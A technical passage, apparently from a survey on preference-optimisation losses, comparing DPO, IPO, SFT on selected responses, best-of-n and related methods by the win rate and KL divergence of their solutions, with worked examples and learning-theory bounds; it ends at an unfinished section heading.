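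The labels follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities and the data is unlimited, but nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. The model can fit those labels only by raising θ. With beta = 1, in the limit where the data contains only these comparisons, the loss is lowest at θ = 1. At that value, the best response has a probability of 0.090, the middle one 0.665 and the worst 0.245. Average reward falls from 1 to 0.845, and the win rate against the starting model falls from 0.5 to 0.468.

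With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would move θ in the right direction. As Gopalan and colleagues note, RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised average reward on any class of models. Language models have billions of parameters instead of one, but there are far more possible responses than parameters, so they can't adjust each response separately either. DPO's consistency therefore depends on the model being able to represent the RLHF optimum, which the usual derivation assumes.

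### Fresh pairs and exact preferences

Sampling new pairs throughout training deals with the mismatch between the data and the model's responses. To isolate the other cause, Zhang and Ranganath assume ideal conditions. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the anchor, and the true preference probability P is known for every pair. The DPO loss becomes

L = −E[ P log P_π + (1 − P) log(1 − P_π) ]

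where P_π is the preference that the model implies, the logistic function of the difference between the two beta-weighted log-ratios, as in the original DPO loss.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that these implied preferences describe how the model reweights responses relative to the reference model, rather than how often it gives each one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that even the RLHF optimum gives the loser more often than the winner if the reference model makes the winner sufficiently less likely. With beta = 2 in the running example, the optimum has probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, so b is the most common answer even though every implied preference is exactly right.

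Two models from Zhang and Ranganath's appendix can be compared with beta set back to 1. One always gives better responses more often than worse ones, while the other gives c far more often than b, even though b is better.

| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Jumbled | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.588 | 0.693 | 0.874 |
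| Orderly | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.638 | 0.708 | 0.863 |

Both models have a lower loss than the starting model, so either would look like progress during training. The jumbled model has the lower loss of the two, but also the lower win rate and the larger divergence. It therefore scores worse on a penalised win-rate objective whatever the value of beta, so DPO lacks even regularised correspondence.

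Splitting the loss by pair shows why. Each implied preference below is the chance that the first response in the pair wins.

| Pair | True preference | Jumbled: implied | Jumbled: loss | Jumbled: share of pairs | Orderly: implied | Orderly: loss | Orderly: share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.399 | 30.7% | 0.867 | 0.330 | 32.3% |
| a and c | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.266 | 27.3% | 0.996 | 0.378 | 22.5% |
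| b and c | 0.600 | 0.145 | 1.221 | 19.3% | 0.972 | 1.444 | 17.7% |
| Same response twice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 22.7% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 27.5% |

The jumbled model wrongly implies that c is better than b. The orderly model correctly implies that b is better, but with a probability of 0.972 when the true probability is 0.6. The logarithmic loss penalises this overconfidence more heavily than the jumbled model's mistake. The orderly model is overconfident because it has almost stopped giving c, which also makes its answers better for readers. Its small reduction in a lowers the win rate by 0.015, but replacing nearly all of c with b raises it by 0.030.

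About two thirds of the difference in loss comes from the last row, where both sides give the same response and the loss is always log 2. Such pairs arise here because there are so few responses, and they almost never occur with long texts. Without them, the jumbled model still has the lower average loss, at 0.557 compared with 0.617 for the orderly one.

The penalised RLHF objective ranks these two models in the same order as win rate does. It is zero for the starting model, 0.253 for the jumbled model and 0.306 for the orderly one. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but they can rank two models that fall short of it in opposite orders.

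Zhang and Ranganath's other online example compares a model with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to one with probabilities of 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. They report losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67, but their stated set-up gives losses of about 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of about 0.51 and 0.78. The lower loss still goes with the lower win rate, so their conclusion holds. However, the example is weaker evidence against DPO than the orderly and jumbled models are. The first model has a KL divergence of 0.02 and the second 1.52, so the first also scores higher on plain win rate with a KL penalty at beta = 1.

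### Other losses on pairs

Zhang and Ranganath extend the argument to direct alignment algorithms in general, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These algorithms' losses average some function f of the prompt and the two responses over a data set. If the pairs don't follow the model's current response frequencies, the average uses the wrong weights. Even with the right weights, the average is an h-win rate only if f is a fixed increasing function of the true preference probability.

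In the first example in this section, the shape of the loss matters little because a response is missing from the data. Any loss that depends only on the ratio π(a)/π(b), including Azar and colleagues' squared loss, has the same value for the model with a win rate of 0.739 and the model with a win rate of 0.453. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, the squared loss and sequence likelihood calibration on a toy problem with a single recorded comparison. All three tended to move a large share of the probability to unrecorded sequences, although the DPO results were noisy.

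With online pairs, the squared loss is also lower for the jumbled model (4.95) than for the orderly one (8.53), even though the jumbled model has the lower win rate. This failure is less worrying than the one for DPO, because both values are far above the squared loss's starting value of 0.25, so a run that successfully minimised the loss would not end at either model.

Importance weighting is an exception to the general argument. It multiplies the preference probability for each recorded response y by π(y)/μ(y), where π is the model's distribution and μ is the distribution that the response came from. The average of these products equals the model's win rate. This method requires data that covers every response the model might give, and the weights can vary enormously for long texts.

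### How much the examples prove

These cases disprove any guarantee that lowering the loss raises the win rate. They involve neither labelling noise nor a shortage of data, so neither can explain the mismatch. But they don't show how often such cases arise in training. Zhang and Ranganath plotted loss against win rate for 5,000 randomly chosen models with a lower loss than the starting model. They still found pairs in which the model with the lower loss had the lower win rate when they started from equal probabilities or made the preferences evenly spaced. However, they sampled the models uniformly from all possible distributions, whereas a training run follows a particular path.

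A small enough first DPO step raises win rate, whatever the model's architecture, if both responses in every pair come from the starting model and that model is also the anchor. Every implied preference is then 0.5, and the gradient of the DPO loss is exactly −2β times the gradient of win rate. In the running example with β = 1, a DPO step pushes the three logits by +0.074, 0 and −0.074, twice as far as a step on win rate would. The mismatch arises when the pairs come from another source or after the model has moved away from its starting point. Only measurements on real runs, such as those in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), can show how often the mismatch matters.

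## Losses designed so that their solution has a high win rate

A surrogate loss can be useful if the model at its minimum has a high win rate, even if the loss does not track win rate at every point. This is a weaker requirement than win-rate correspondence, and several losses meet it. In simple cases we can calculate the minimum exactly and compare losses by how much they raise win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference model.

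### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take one prompt, and write q(y) again for the average chance that response y beats the anchor. Direct win-rate optimisation with a KL penalty maximises

E[ q(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over all models π. To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( q(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives q(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for q(y) turns the objective into

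β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. π* is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the average preference q(y) divided by β. The same algebra works for any h-win rate, with the average of h(P) in place of q(y). If h is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the formula becomes the RLHF optimum.

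In the three-response example, setting beta to 0.1 multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(3.72), or about 41. The optimum gives probability 0.863 to a, 0.104 to b and 0.033 to c. Its win rate is 0.818, as mentioned earlier, and its KL divergence is 1.615.

The same beta, however, restrains a model less in RLHF than in plain win-rate training, so beta alone does not determine how far the model moves. At beta = 1, the optimum for plain win rate can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), while the RLHF optimum has no such limit.

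| Objective | Beta | KL divergence of the optimum | Win rate of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 1 | 0.010 | 0.520 |
| Average reward (RLHF) | 1 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| Plain win rate | 0.174 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| Plain win rate | 0.1 | 1.615 | 0.818 |

At beta = 1, RLHF seems to have a win-rate advantage of 17 percentage points. When beta is adjusted so that both optima have the same KL divergence, their win rates differ by only about 0.01 percentage points. An experiment that compares two objectives at equal beta may therefore measure little more than how far each objective moved the model.

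### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues wanted the solution for plain win rate without reinforcement learning. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), takes its name from the identity transform, which leaves the preference probability unchanged. Write s(y) for log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). At the optimum above, every pair of responses satisfies

s(y) − s(y′) = ( q(y) − q(y′) ) / β

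A squared loss could push the left side towards the right, but nobody knows q for each response. IPO uses the recorded winner and loser instead:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ]

Every pair has the same target, and averaging over many pairs gives the correct values, as in ONPO's regression. At the minimum of the loss, s(y) exceeds the average s by ( q(y) − 0.5 ) / β, as π* requires.

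This holds only if both responses in each pair come independently from the anchor. Azar and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique if the anchor covers exactly the same responses as the reference model. The anchor is the distribution that produced the data, so with a public data set IPO finds the best trade-off against the responses in that data set, not against the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the pairs link all the responses, a flexible model can fit every pair at once, so DPO's minimum does not depend on how often each pair appears.

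IPO's main advantage over DPO is in how it handles near-certain preferences. On the logit scale, a rise in preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the logit is infinite, and minimising the DPO loss gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of beta. A response can easily win every comparison by chance. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the true preference for the better response is 0.8, and there is a 51% chance that three labels all favour it.

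Suppose instead that IPO is trained on the same one-sided data, with two responses that the reference model produces equally often. Their average preferences are 0.75 and 0.25, so the solution favours the preferred response by odds of exp(0.5/β) to 1. These odds still depend on β, and are about 1.6 to 1 at β = 1 and 148 to 1 at β = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem than DPO because its reward model, which developers usually regularise, never reaches infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Stopping training early can provide some of it, but then the model does not reach the minimum that justified using the loss.

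### When DPO and RLHF share a solution

Azar and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even without the Bradley-Terry assumption. DPO fits a reward model with a logistic loss, writing each reward as β · s(y). If the language model can represent any distribution, every reward function corresponds to some language model, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO gives the same answer as fitting a reward model to the same data and then finding the RLHF optimum for it. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, though, this shared solution need not maximise logit-win rate.

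The agreement fails when the model is too restricted to represent the RLHF optimum, as in the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. It also fails when the RLHF reward model is deliberately underfitted, or when missing pairs leave DPO with several minima.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* claims that there is a further condition. It argues that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair more probability than the other one. This requires

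log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β

so the reference model must not favour the worse response too strongly. When the condition fails, the paper argues, DPO increases the winner's probability relative to the reference model without making the winner more likely than the loser.

The running example shows that the condition is not necessary for a shared optimum. At beta = 2, it fails for a and b because the RLHF optimum gives b more often than a. That optimum still minimises the DPO loss, since it implies the correct preference for every pair. When label frequencies are accurate, the condition only determines whether the shared optimum ranks the preferred response first.

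The paper adds that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct the model's ranking. At the start of training, though, every pair has a gradient weight of one half, whichever response the reference model favours. The weight then falls as the implied preference becomes more certain. This can slow training but does not change DPO's optimum.

The paper's remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds terms to the RLHF objective that favour the preferred response. These terms move the solution away from the RLHF optimum, so they cannot increase average reward for a given KL divergence. The paper reports state-of-the-art benchmark results, but these would have to come from an effect such as easier optimisation or less damage from scarce labels, not from a better solution to the original problem.

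### Training on selected responses

The loss for SFT on preferred responses has no beta, so its solution has a fixed win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give an exact formula for it when both responses in each pair come from the starting model μ:

WinRate = 0.5 + 2 · Var[ q(y) ]

where the variance is over the starting model's responses, and the right-hand side is averaged over prompts. The proof is short. A perfectly trained model gives y a probability proportional to μ(y) q(y). The sum of μ(y) q(y) is 0.5, because the starting model wins half its comparisons with itself, so the trained model's distribution is 2 μ(y) q(y). Its win rate is

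Σ 2 μ(y) q(y)² = 2 · E[ q(y)² ] = 2 · ( Var[ q(y) ] + 0.25 )

In the three-response example, the variance is 0.0173, which gives the win rate of 0.535 found earlier. The identity objective at beta = 0.1 gives a win rate of 0.818.

SFT achieves nearly all the improvement in win rate available at its KL divergence of 0.030. The highest possible win rate at that divergence is 0.535, which matches SFT's to three decimal places. SFT's win rate is low because it moves the model so little, and its loss gives developers no way to move the model further.

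The formula also shows why variety in the training responses matters. If every response to a prompt is equally likely to win, the variance is zero and SFT on winners cannot help. If instead the better response always wins and no single response has appreciable probability, q(y) is the response's quantile among the starting model's responses. This quantile is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3.

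No other pattern of preferences can give a win rate above 2/3 in one round. The lowest-ranked fraction m of responses win half the comparisons among themselves, so their average chance of winning is at least m/2. The average is exactly m/2 in the uniform case, where they lose every comparison with higher-ranked responses. Average preferences therefore cannot be more spread out than a uniform distribution.

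A stricter filter does better than simply keeping winners. Let F(y) be the chance that a filter keeps response y. SFT on the kept responses produces a model proportional to μ(y) F(y), and Zhang and Ranganath show that

WinRate = 0.5 + Cov[ F(y), q(y) ] / E[ F(y) ]

The gain is large when the filter favours responses with high average preference and keeps few responses. Keeping every winner sets F equal to q and gives the earlier formula. If the filter keeps only the top tenth in the uniform case, q lies between 0.9 and 1 for every kept response, and the win rate is 0.95. In the three-response example, the top tenth is exactly response a, so this filter reaches the maximum of 0.872. However, developers need to score many responses to each prompt and discard 90% of them.

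They could also repeat the mild filter by sampling pairs from the newly trained model and keeping the better response in each. In the uniform case, with perfect training, this is equivalent to keeping the best of four original responses, and it would raise the win rate against the original model to 0.80.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling reaches the same distribution without training. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compare best-of-n sampling with the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They assume that the better response always wins and that rewards are continuous.

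Under those assumptions, write u for a response's quantile among the reference model's responses. Best-of-n multiplies the density of responses at u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging u and the logarithm of this factor gives

WinRate = n / (n + 1)

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL-regularised optimum instead multiplies the density by exp(cu)/Z, where c = 1/β and Z = (exp(c) − 1)/c. Since u is the chance of beating a reference response, the optimum's win rate is the average of u:

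WinRate = 1 / (1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c

The logarithm of the factor is cu − log Z, so

KL = c · WinRate − log( (exp(c) − 1)/c )

Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 0.636. At the same KL divergence, the optimum has c = 4.92 and a win rate of 0.804.

| Method | KL divergence | Win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, or SFT on winners | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
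| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Best-of-8 | 1.204 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| SFT on the top tenth | 2.303 | 0.950 | 0.963 |

Gui and colleagues find that the win rate of best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the optimum, with the largest gap at n = 2. The hard cut-off at the top tenth is less efficient, since best-of-19 has the same win rate, 0.95, at a lower KL divergence of 1.997. Because text is discrete, the true KL divergence of best-of-n is somewhat smaller than the formula's value. Gui and colleagues, citing Beirami and colleagues, treat that value as an upper bound. The difference is small for long texts.

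The three-response example violates both assumptions, because the better response sometimes loses and each response has substantial probability. If a reward model ranks the three responses correctly, best-of-4 gives them probabilities of 0.344, 0.631 and 0.026. Its win rate is 0.626 at a KL divergence of 0.501, while the highest win rate possible at that divergence is 0.666. Much of the divergence comes from replacing c with b, although b wins only 60% of their comparisons. How close best-of-4 comes to the optimum therefore depends on how consistently the better response wins, and people who compare responses often disagree.

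Real reward models also make ranking mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure these by ε, roughly the share of pairs from the reference model that the learned and true rewards order differently. They compare best-of-n with any other policy π† that one might hope to match, and prove that its shortfall in true win rate is at most of the order of

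n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M(π† ‖ π_ref), with M = n / log(1/ε)

E_M adds up, over all responses, any amount by which the probability under π† exceeds M times the probability under the reference model. If π† always answers a in the running example, a is ten times as likely as under the reference model, so E_M is 1 − M/10 until M reaches 10 and zero afterwards. The E_M term falls as n grows, because more samples are more likely to include a rare good response. The other term rises, because with more samples the selected response is more likely to be one that the reward model scores too highly.

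Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that only samples from the reference model and scores the samples. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for average true reward. The results differ because a rare response with an enormous reward can change the average reward a lot, but its effect on win rate is limited by how often it occurs. The theorem supports using best-of-n when win rate is the goal, but it leaves out constants and assumes that the better response always wins, so a developer can't use it to choose n.

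Sriraman and Block's alternative draws n samples and returns one of the best n/M at random. Its bound replaces the first term with M · ε plus a term of order 1/n, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee. With M = 10 and many samples, its win rate under the learned reward is 0.95, the same as for SFT on the top tenth.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n makes every answer n times as expensive to generate. Gui and colleagues therefore train a model to produce the same distribution in a single draw. Their method, BoNBoN, samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the best and the worst. Its loss combines two parts:

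α · SFT loss on the best response + (1 − α) · squared loss on the best and worst

The squared loss has the same form as IPO's, but its target is the average log-ratio difference between the best and worst responses under best-of-n. That average depends only on n, so there is no beta to tune. It equals (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18.2 for n = 8.

The SFT and squared-loss parts each compensate for a weakness in the other. SFT ignores the losing responses and learned little from the data in the experiments. The squared loss used the data more efficiently, but it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the worst response falls faster. In practice, much of the lost probability went to very long responses. The SFT part discourages this by keeping the best response likely.

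The squared loss has a slightly different minimum from the other part, although Gui and colleagues say that best-of-n minimises both. At n = 2, the squared loss is exactly the IPO loss with beta = 0.5, whose solution multiplies the density by a factor proportional to exp(2u), whereas best-of-2 multiplies it by 2u. The IPO solution has a win rate of 0.657, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on dialogue and summarisation. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and side effects than DPO, IPO or SFT, even when those methods also trained on the best and worst of eight responses. DPO and IPO models with win rates comparable to BoNBoN's nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL divergence reflected this change poorly, so models with similar estimates can write quite differently. The same reward model selected the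 training responses and scored the results, so the experiments did not test whether BoNBoN exploits a judge's mistakes.

### Replacing a reward with its quantile

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning but replaces a response's raw reward with the share of reference responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. This calibrated reward equals q(y) when the better response always wins, so using it in ordinary RLHF gives the solution for plain win rate.

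Calibration also removes differences of scale between prompts. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 on one prompt and from 0 to 0.1 on another. With the same beta, RLHF changes the model far more on the first prompt, even if both rewards order responses equally well. Calibrated rewards stay the same under any increasing transformation of the raw rewards. In the continuous case, the optimum has the same win rate and KL divergence on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues used a trained reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The raw scores were far from uniformly distributed on most prompts, and the size of the departure varied between prompts.

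Before training, their method draws K responses per prompt from the reference model and stores their rewards. With K = 100, by a standard bound, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within 0.136 of the true ones with 95% probability. The estimates cannot exceed 1, so if a trained model regularly beats all 100 stored responses, almost everything it writes gets a reward of 1, which leaves little signal for further training.

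Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, and used a larger model to judge its responses. They compared calibrated rewards with IPO, uncalibrated RLHF, BoNBoN and BOND, another method that imitates best-of-n. At a given KL divergence, calibration gave higher win rates than the other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and about the same win rates as the best of them on summarisation. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% to 78% of pairs, so small differences between methods may not reflect what people prefer.

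Calibration performed about the same as GRPO, which also puts rewards on a common scale within each prompt but does so with groups of responses sampled during training. The similar results suggest that the benefit comes more from putting rewards on a comparable scale than from the exact method. Calibration's advantage is that it doesn't need those extra responses during training, although it needs 100 stored responses per prompt beforehand.

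Transforming the calibrated reward further changes the solution. If the transformation is the logarithm and beta = 1/(n − 1), the optimum is exactly the best-of-n distribution, since exp((n − 1) log u) equals u^(n−1), where u is the calibrated reward. Balashankar and colleagues also choose transformations for models that will be used with best-of-n sampling after training. Training for the win rate of single answers was suboptimal for this use. An exponential transformation, which gives more weight to the highest quantiles, raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation compared with the best alternative.

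### Objectives for several answers

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study a related objective called max@k, the expected reward of the best of k answers. Here the reference model still answers once, while the trained model gets k attempts. With the reference quantile as the reward and a KL penalty, they derive the optimum explicitly. It multiplies the density of each response by

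C + z^k / β

where z is the response's quantile among the trained model's own responses, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. For k = 1, this reduces to the exponential reweighting derived earlier.

For k = 2 and beta = 0.2, the KL divergence of the optimum is 0.367. One answer from this model beats a reference answer 72.6% of the time, and the better of two answers does so 86.9% of the time. The k = 1 optimum with the same KL divergence gets 73.8% and 86.0%. Training for the better of two answers lowers the single-answer win rate by about one percentage point and raises the best-of-two win rate by about one. It also leaves the worst responses with 35% of their original probability, compared with 12% for the k = 1 optimum, so the model keeps more variety. This comparison also has to match KL divergence rather than beta, because the k = 1 optimum at beta = 0.2 would have a KL divergence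 of 0.650.

Matrenok and colleagues tested the idea on code generation with Qwen3-4B-Base, using the share of test cases passed as the raw reward. Training with k = 1 usually improved the score of a single answer the most. Training with k = 2 or 4 improved that score slightly less but did better when the model could make many attempts. These results support the trade-off between one answer and several, but they don't measure its size for win rate because the scores are based on passed tests rather than a judge's preferences. The theory also assumes no ties, but many programs pass the same number of tests.

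### A good solution is not a guide to the path

All these results apply to a model at the minimum of its loss. A training step towards that minimum may not raise win rate, even with unlimited data from the right distribution. This happens with IPO at beta = 0.1 in the three-response example, with both responses in each pair drawn from the anchor.

| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | IPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
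|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 25.00 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Model with more a | 0.24, 0.47, 0.29 | 23.45 | 0.562 | 0.088 |
| Model with less c | 0.20, 0.61, 0.19 | 23.40 | 0.557 | 0.118 |
| IPO solution | 0.86, 0.10, 0.03 | 21.53 | 0.818 | 1.615 |

Both intermediate models improve on the starting model. The one with less c has a lower loss, but also a lower win rate and a larger KL divergence. IPO therefore lacks even regularised correspondence, although it has exactly the same solution as direct win-rate optimisation.

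The mismatch arises because the loss weights errors by how often responses appear in the data, where *a* makes up only 10% of responses. Producing *c* less often brings the log-ratios of a common response closer to their targets, but producing *a* more often raises win rate more. A developer who stops either run early would do better to choose between checkpoints by measuring win rate than by comparing losses.

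## What learning theory guarantees when a pairwise loss is minimised

If DPO's loss on preference pairs is close enough to the lowest value that any predictor could reach, the model must order most pairs correctly. This property, called ranking consistency, means that driving a surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error in ordering pairs to its minimum. It comes from classification theory, which also gives rates for how fast the error falls. Ranking consistency does not guarantee a high win rate, so showing that the model's own responses win more often requires a separate argument.

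### From classification to preference pairs

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of mistakes a spam filter makes, because a small change to the filter usually leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ(u), where u is the filter's score in favour of the correct class.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which surrogate losses are reliable. According to the summary in Kallus (2025), *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, they showed that a convex surrogate is reliable exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. Steinwart (2007), in *How to Compare Different Loss Functions and Their Risks*, developed comparisons between losses in general.

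DPO is a classifier of this kind. Its input is a prompt with two responses, y and y′, and its score u is the difference between their beta-weighted log-ratios. If y wins with probability η, the expected loss on the pair is

η φ(u) + (1 − η) φ(−u)

The slope of this expression at u = 0 is (2η − 1) φ′(0). When η is above 0.5 and φ′(0) is negative, the slope is negative, so the loss is lowest at some positive u, which ranks the pair correctly. The logistic loss meets this condition on φ′(0) because its slope at zero is −0.5.

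*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* applies this theory to preference accuracy, the share of labels that agree with the sign of u, with half credit for ties. By this measure, DPO gets a pair right when training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

### How fast the error falls

Let q = σ(u) be the preference that the model implies for a pair, and η the true preference. If the model orders the pair wrongly, q is on the wrong side of 0.5, and the mistake costs |2η − 1| in accuracy, which is at most 2|η − q|. The excess logistic loss on the pair, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is the KL divergence between a coin with probability η and one with probability q. Pinsker's inequality makes this at least 2(η − q)². Combining the two and averaging over pairs gives

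lost accuracy ≤ √2 · √(excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.02 can therefore accompany a drop of 0.2 in accuracy. For example, if judges prefer one response in every pair 60% of the time and the model very slightly favours the other, its accuracy is 0.4 instead of 0.6, but its excess loss is only 0.0201.

The guarantee is much stronger when judges agree. If the better response wins at least 90% of the time in every pair, each misordered pair has an excess loss of at least 0.368, so an average excess loss of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points. The square root in the general bound comes from near-ties, where misordering a pair lowers accuracy least.

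The hinge loss, φ(u) = max(0, 1 − u), has a linear rate even with near-ties. For a pair with η above 0.5, its lowest expected value is 2(1 − η), at u = 1, while any u at or below zero gives at least 1. Misordering the pair therefore adds at least 2η − 1 to the expected loss and lowers accuracy by exactly 2η − 1, so an excess hinge loss of 0.02 limits the drop in accuracy to 0.02.

Despite its faster rate, the hinge loss has a solution that does not show how strong preferences are, because its target is u = 1 for both a 60% preference and a 99% preference. A single score per response also cannot meet this target on all pairs. If a scores 1 above b and b scores 1 above c, then a scores 2 above c. In the three-response example, the best scores order every pair correctly but still have an excess hinge loss of 0.0095 over pairs of different responses. When the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the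 excess logistic loss can reach zero.

Kallus proves a guarantee about the trained policy itself. His method, semiparametric preference optimisation, assumes that preferences depend on a difference in rewards, but not that the curve connecting them is logistic. One version of the method compares pairs with other pairs. Write s_i for how much the model's log-ratio for the winner exceeds that for the loser in pair i. The loss averages

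log( 1 + exp( −s_i − s_j ) )

over all combinations of pairs i and j. An excess ε in such a loss bounds the error in ranking pairs against one another by a constant times √ε. That ranking error in turn bounds the squared distance between the learned scores and the correct ones, which takes another square root. The policy error is therefore at most of order ε^(1/4).

| Guarantee | Error allowed by excess loss ε | Cut in ε needed to make the bound ten times smaller |
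|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, order of pairs | ε | 10 times |
| Logistic loss (DPO), order of pairs | √(2ε) | 100 times |
| Pairs-of-pairs logistic loss, policy | constant × ε^(1/4) | 10,000 times |

Kallus calls the fourth-root rate a conservative worst case, which clearer preferences can improve. A small policy error also implies a small difference in win rate, but his proof requires every response to have either zero probability under the reference model or at least some fixed minimum. Converting the policy bound into a win-rate bound means dividing by that minimum, which is extremely small for long texts.

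Kallus's experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, gives more support to the method's purpose than to the rate. A reward model generated artificial preferences for 5,000 prompts, and Kallus varied the connecting curve. As the curve moved away from the logistic one, DPO's average reward fell, while his methods were less affected. He treats the result as qualitative because there were only four runs.

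### Lowest possible loss and lowest reachable loss

Excess loss is hard to observe because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. For the logistic loss, that minimum is 0.673 if preferences split 60/40 on every pair, and zero if they are unanimous on every pair. A training loss of 0.68 could therefore be close to the minimum or far above it.

DPO also cannot always reach the lowest possible pairwise loss. If three responses form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each is preferred to the next 80% of the time, DPO minimises its loss by scoring all three equally. This leaves an excess loss of 0.193 on pairs of different responses, which a larger network would not reduce. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves a general lower bound on the excess loss, which depends on how far the log-odds around each triangle of responses are from adding up to zero.

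Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measure excess loss from a more practical baseline, the best loss that a given class of models can reach. They prove that no useful guarantee then exists for DPO or other standard pairwise losses. Their theorem assumes that the class includes a model that scores all responses equally, and that for any pair some model in the class gets the order right. It also assumes that some pairs are so similar that every model in the class gives both responses nearly the same score. The proof builds one bad case:

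1. Put all the data on one such pair, in which y′ always beats y. Suppose no model can separate their scores by more than 0.01.
2. The lowest loss that any model in the class can reach is then 0.688, taking beta as 1.
3. The model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693, so its excess is only 0.005. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a choice of y, so this model is wrong every time.
4. Another model in the class orders the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is zero. As the largest possible separation shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero while the error of the equal-scores model stays at 100%.

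Any bound that holds for every data distribution must therefore allow 100% error even at zero excess loss. The treatment of ties makes no real difference, because a model that favours y by a tiny amount has almost the same loss and is also always wrong.

This is consistent with the square-root bound. The lowest loss any predictor could reach on this pair is zero, so the equal-scores model has an excess loss of 0.693 relative to that minimum. The bound then allows an error of up to 1.18, which is no restriction because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

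Mohri and Zhong also write that minimising the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, which is true of the loss's excess over that of the best model in the class, but not of the loss itself. Each misordered pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.693, so a model with an average loss of 0.07 misorders at most about 10% of the labelled pairs.

### How far the negative theorem reaches

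The theorem describes a worst case over all possible data, in which the responses in every pair are nearly identical. If such pairs make up 3% of a data set, they can add at most three percentage points to the ordering error. They often affect win rate even less, because swapping two nearly identical answers rarely changes a judge's opinion. The exceptions are answers in which a small difference matters a lot, such as one wrong digit in a calculation.

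It is also uncertain whether real language models meet the theorem's conditions. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do, because neural networks are continuous functions. But the same paper includes a positive theorem for finite data with unanimous labels, where DPO's loss can go to zero and the ordering error then goes to zero too. This second theorem assumes that the model's scores can be multiplied by any factor. No class of models can satisfy both sets of assumptions, because if one model separates a pair even slightly, multiplying its scores can separate the pair by any amount.

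Which theorem is closer to practice depends on how far apart training can push the scores. Mohri and Zhong suggest that fine-tuning limits this, especially low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Noisy labels limit it too, because pushing the scores further apart increases the loss on every pair with a minority label.

### Requiring a margin

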